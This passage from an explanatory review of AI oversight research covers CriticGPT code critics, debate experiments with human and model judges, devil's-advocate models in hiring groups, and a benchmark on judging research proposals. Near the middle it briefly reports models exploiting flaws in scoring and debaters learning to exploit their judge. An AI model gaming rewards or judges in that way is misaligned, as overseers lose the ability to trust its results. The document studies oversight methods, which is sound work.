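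CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Raters preferred the AI's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made. The second set gave human reviewers an advantage, because it contained only bugs that a person had already found.

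### What people added to the critic

The researchers also gave some reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a draft, which they could edit, delete or add to. The table compares the resulting critiques with those written by people alone and by CriticGPT alone.

| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented faults and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
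| People with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The team did not find more bugs than the critic alone, partly because people often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting comments can remove invented faults, but a team has to add comments to report bugs that the critic missed.

CriticGPT had a setting that controlled the length of its critiques, and longer critiques identified more real problems but also included more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting that covered as many real ones. The team showed augmentation without complementarity in finding bugs, but it achieved a better balance between real and invented problems than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

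The critic also found problems in answers in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When it objected to such an answer, a contractor who read the objection agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only the answers the critic picked out, and some contractors may have believed an objection that was wrong.

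These results are dated. The code was short and in a single file, whereas current agents work across whole projects, and AI review has become routine at companies like the one He and colleagues studied. The division of labour, in which the AI raises many objections and the person rejects the bad ones, may have outlasted the model.

### Debaters who have read the story

A reviewer who can't tell a real fault from an invented one gains little from a critic. Debate is meant to help by giving every claim an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

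Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters had read. Each debater defended one answer and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The human experts included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 played the same roles in separate sessions.

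| Judges' accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultant | 74% | 80% |
| Consultant, when arguing for the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |

With skilled human experts, debate did better than consultancy by ten points (*p* = 0.04). With GPT-4 it made no clear difference, perhaps because GPT-4 argued poorly for false answers and judges often noticed. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing for false answers. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added the consultants and GPT-4 partway through.

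Each judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who stopped at once at 50:50 would score −1. One who was 90% sure after two extensions would score −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than if they had stopped at once at 50:50. They were usually right, but confident mistakes and long sessions lowered their scores sharply. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

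In about half of the wrong decisions with human consultants, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong decisions in debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. More skilled debaters could fix that, though they might also cause new mistakes when arguing the dishonest side. In a third of the wrong decisions in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or straight after changing sides, before anyone could reply. A rule requiring one more round would prevent this.

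The comparison also makes debate look better than it is, because an AI system in ordinary use is right far more than half of the time. If half of the human consultants were honest, the figures imply that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If 90% of the consultants had been honest and judges had behaved the same way, judges would have been right about 85% of the time, as good as in debate, and someone who simply believed the consultant would have been right 90% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied judges who knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always, and concluded that it is difficult to give them meaningful help.

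### Why the debaters must know more than the judge

A judge who has the same information as the debaters and reasons as well as they do could answer the question directly, so a debate would only add a persuasive case for the wrong answer. With the stories, the debaters knew things the judge didn't and could share some of them. They revealed only 3.5% of the text in an average debate, but each had a reason to quote the passage that most damaged the other's case, and the judge could trust the quotations without trusting either debater.

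*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of gap, with language models debating questions about a story that the human judges could not read. Judges were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more.

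The results are weaker without such a gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. They also cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate made no clear difference for the DeepMind fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves and so depended less on what the debaters revealed.

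### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The story experiments used judges with no prior opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues (2025), instead used claims about Covid-19, on which many people had firm views. Judges were more accurate after debates than after sessions with a single AI consultant.

Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

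| Who decided | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended with the right answer, which is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the consultant group, so it had more mistakes to correct, and even random changes of answer would have raised its accuracy towards 50%.

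Voting helped more than discussion, and when people discussed the question after reading the debate, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the pooled data, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard the less confident judgments, but would keep only about a quarter of the total.

Developers might prefer AI judges because they are cheaper, but debate helps them less reliably. In tests without any planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

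Debate is a promising aid for human judges who lack information, but it does not make them reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research comparing four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success in every game fell as the supervised system grew stronger. It also cites a recent training experiment in which debate reduced the rewards that models earned by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and another in which debate improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

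### A devil's advocate in a hiring decision

Unlike debaters, who argue for both answers, a devil's advocate only opposes the one people favour. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a language model that played devil's advocate, among other things. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chatted online to choose the best job candidate. Some facts were available to everyone and others to only one member, so each group had to pool what its members knew. The researchers randomly assigned groups to work without help, with a model that messaged the whole group, or with one that messaged each member privately.

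The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate was 32.6% without the model and 56.5% with it. The model did not have the right answer, so the groups can't have improved by copying it. They must have made better use of their own information, which doesn't require relying on the AI's judgment. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a devil's advocate would reduce over-reliance on an AI that recommends an answer.

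The study also can't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because the model summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak too. In a task that depends on sharing private facts, encouragement alone might produce much of the gain. To find out, researchers would need separate groups in which the model only argued against the favoured candidate.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said they felt less isolated when an AI devil's advocate also disagreed with the others. But the AI's effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the energy if the outcome stayed the same.

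People have a good reason to stop listening to an AI that always objects. The person in the 100-case example is right 80 times, so a devil's advocate that opposed every answer would be wrong 80 times. An AI that gave its own independent view would disagree 29 times and be right in 17 of those cases, so its disagreement is itself evidence that the person may be wrong. An automatic objection is useful only if it contains a fact or argument that the person can check, and someone who has read dozens of weak objections may stop checking, as Anthropic's testers may have done with permission prompts. McAleese and colleagues recorded that reviewers often deleted the critic's comments, but not whether they deleted more of the correct ones over time.

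### Critics with the same blind spots

A critic can object only to faults that it recognises. OpenAI started CriticGPT and the ChatGPT it was compared with from the same partly trained model, so they may have had some of the same gaps in knowledge. The planted bugs could not reveal any shared gaps, because people had made them, and the natural bugs were ones that a person had already spotted. Neither test would have included faults that both people and GPT-4 tended to overlook, which are the kind that lead to mutual confirmation.

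A critic model from another company may help, but Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors were more correlated with Gemini's than with people's. Debate has the same weakness when both debaters are copies of one model. If neither detects that a source is out of date, the judge will see both sides agree on a false fact.

Carro and colleagues found signs that mixing models helps when AIs discuss an answer. They gave some AI judges a true general belief and others a false one, then had seven judges discuss each debate. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer.

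| Minority judge's general belief | Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Seven judges from mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the judge gave up the right answer | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| False, and the judge adopted the right answer | 8.6% | 27.8% |

When the judges were identical, a lone dissenter was more likely to give up a correct view during discussion than to adopt one. The reverse was true in panels that mixed different models, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. However, the researchers also gave the mixed judges different personas, with details such as age, so the models may not account for the whole difference. The judges also held false beliefs because they were instructed to, and such beliefs may not behave like the mistakes that models make on their own.

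### Choosing between research proposals

A programmer can run code to see whether an AI critic has found a real bug, but nobody can quickly check an objection to a research proposal. The person reading the objection therefore has to rely more on the critic's judgment of what matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that judgment on proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who were strongly confident. These should be among the easier choices. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is not clearly better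 than guessing.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If these are among the same 92 pairs, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers it. A critic that did this would favour a proposal that answered the question closely over one that was more worth doing.

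Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although they were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* uses researchers' opinions as its standard, and those researchers may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that both sides had too little to work with, estimating that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noting that Fable 5 apparently couldn't search the web. More time might change both scores.

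Models do much better when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight fixed research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the compute (a factor of 2.3, interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could see the result of each experiment before designing the next, whereas a model that compares two proposals on paper gets no such correction. A research group could therefore let an AI plan experiments towards a measurable goal, but treat its criticism of proposals as points to check and have people decide which proposals to pursue.
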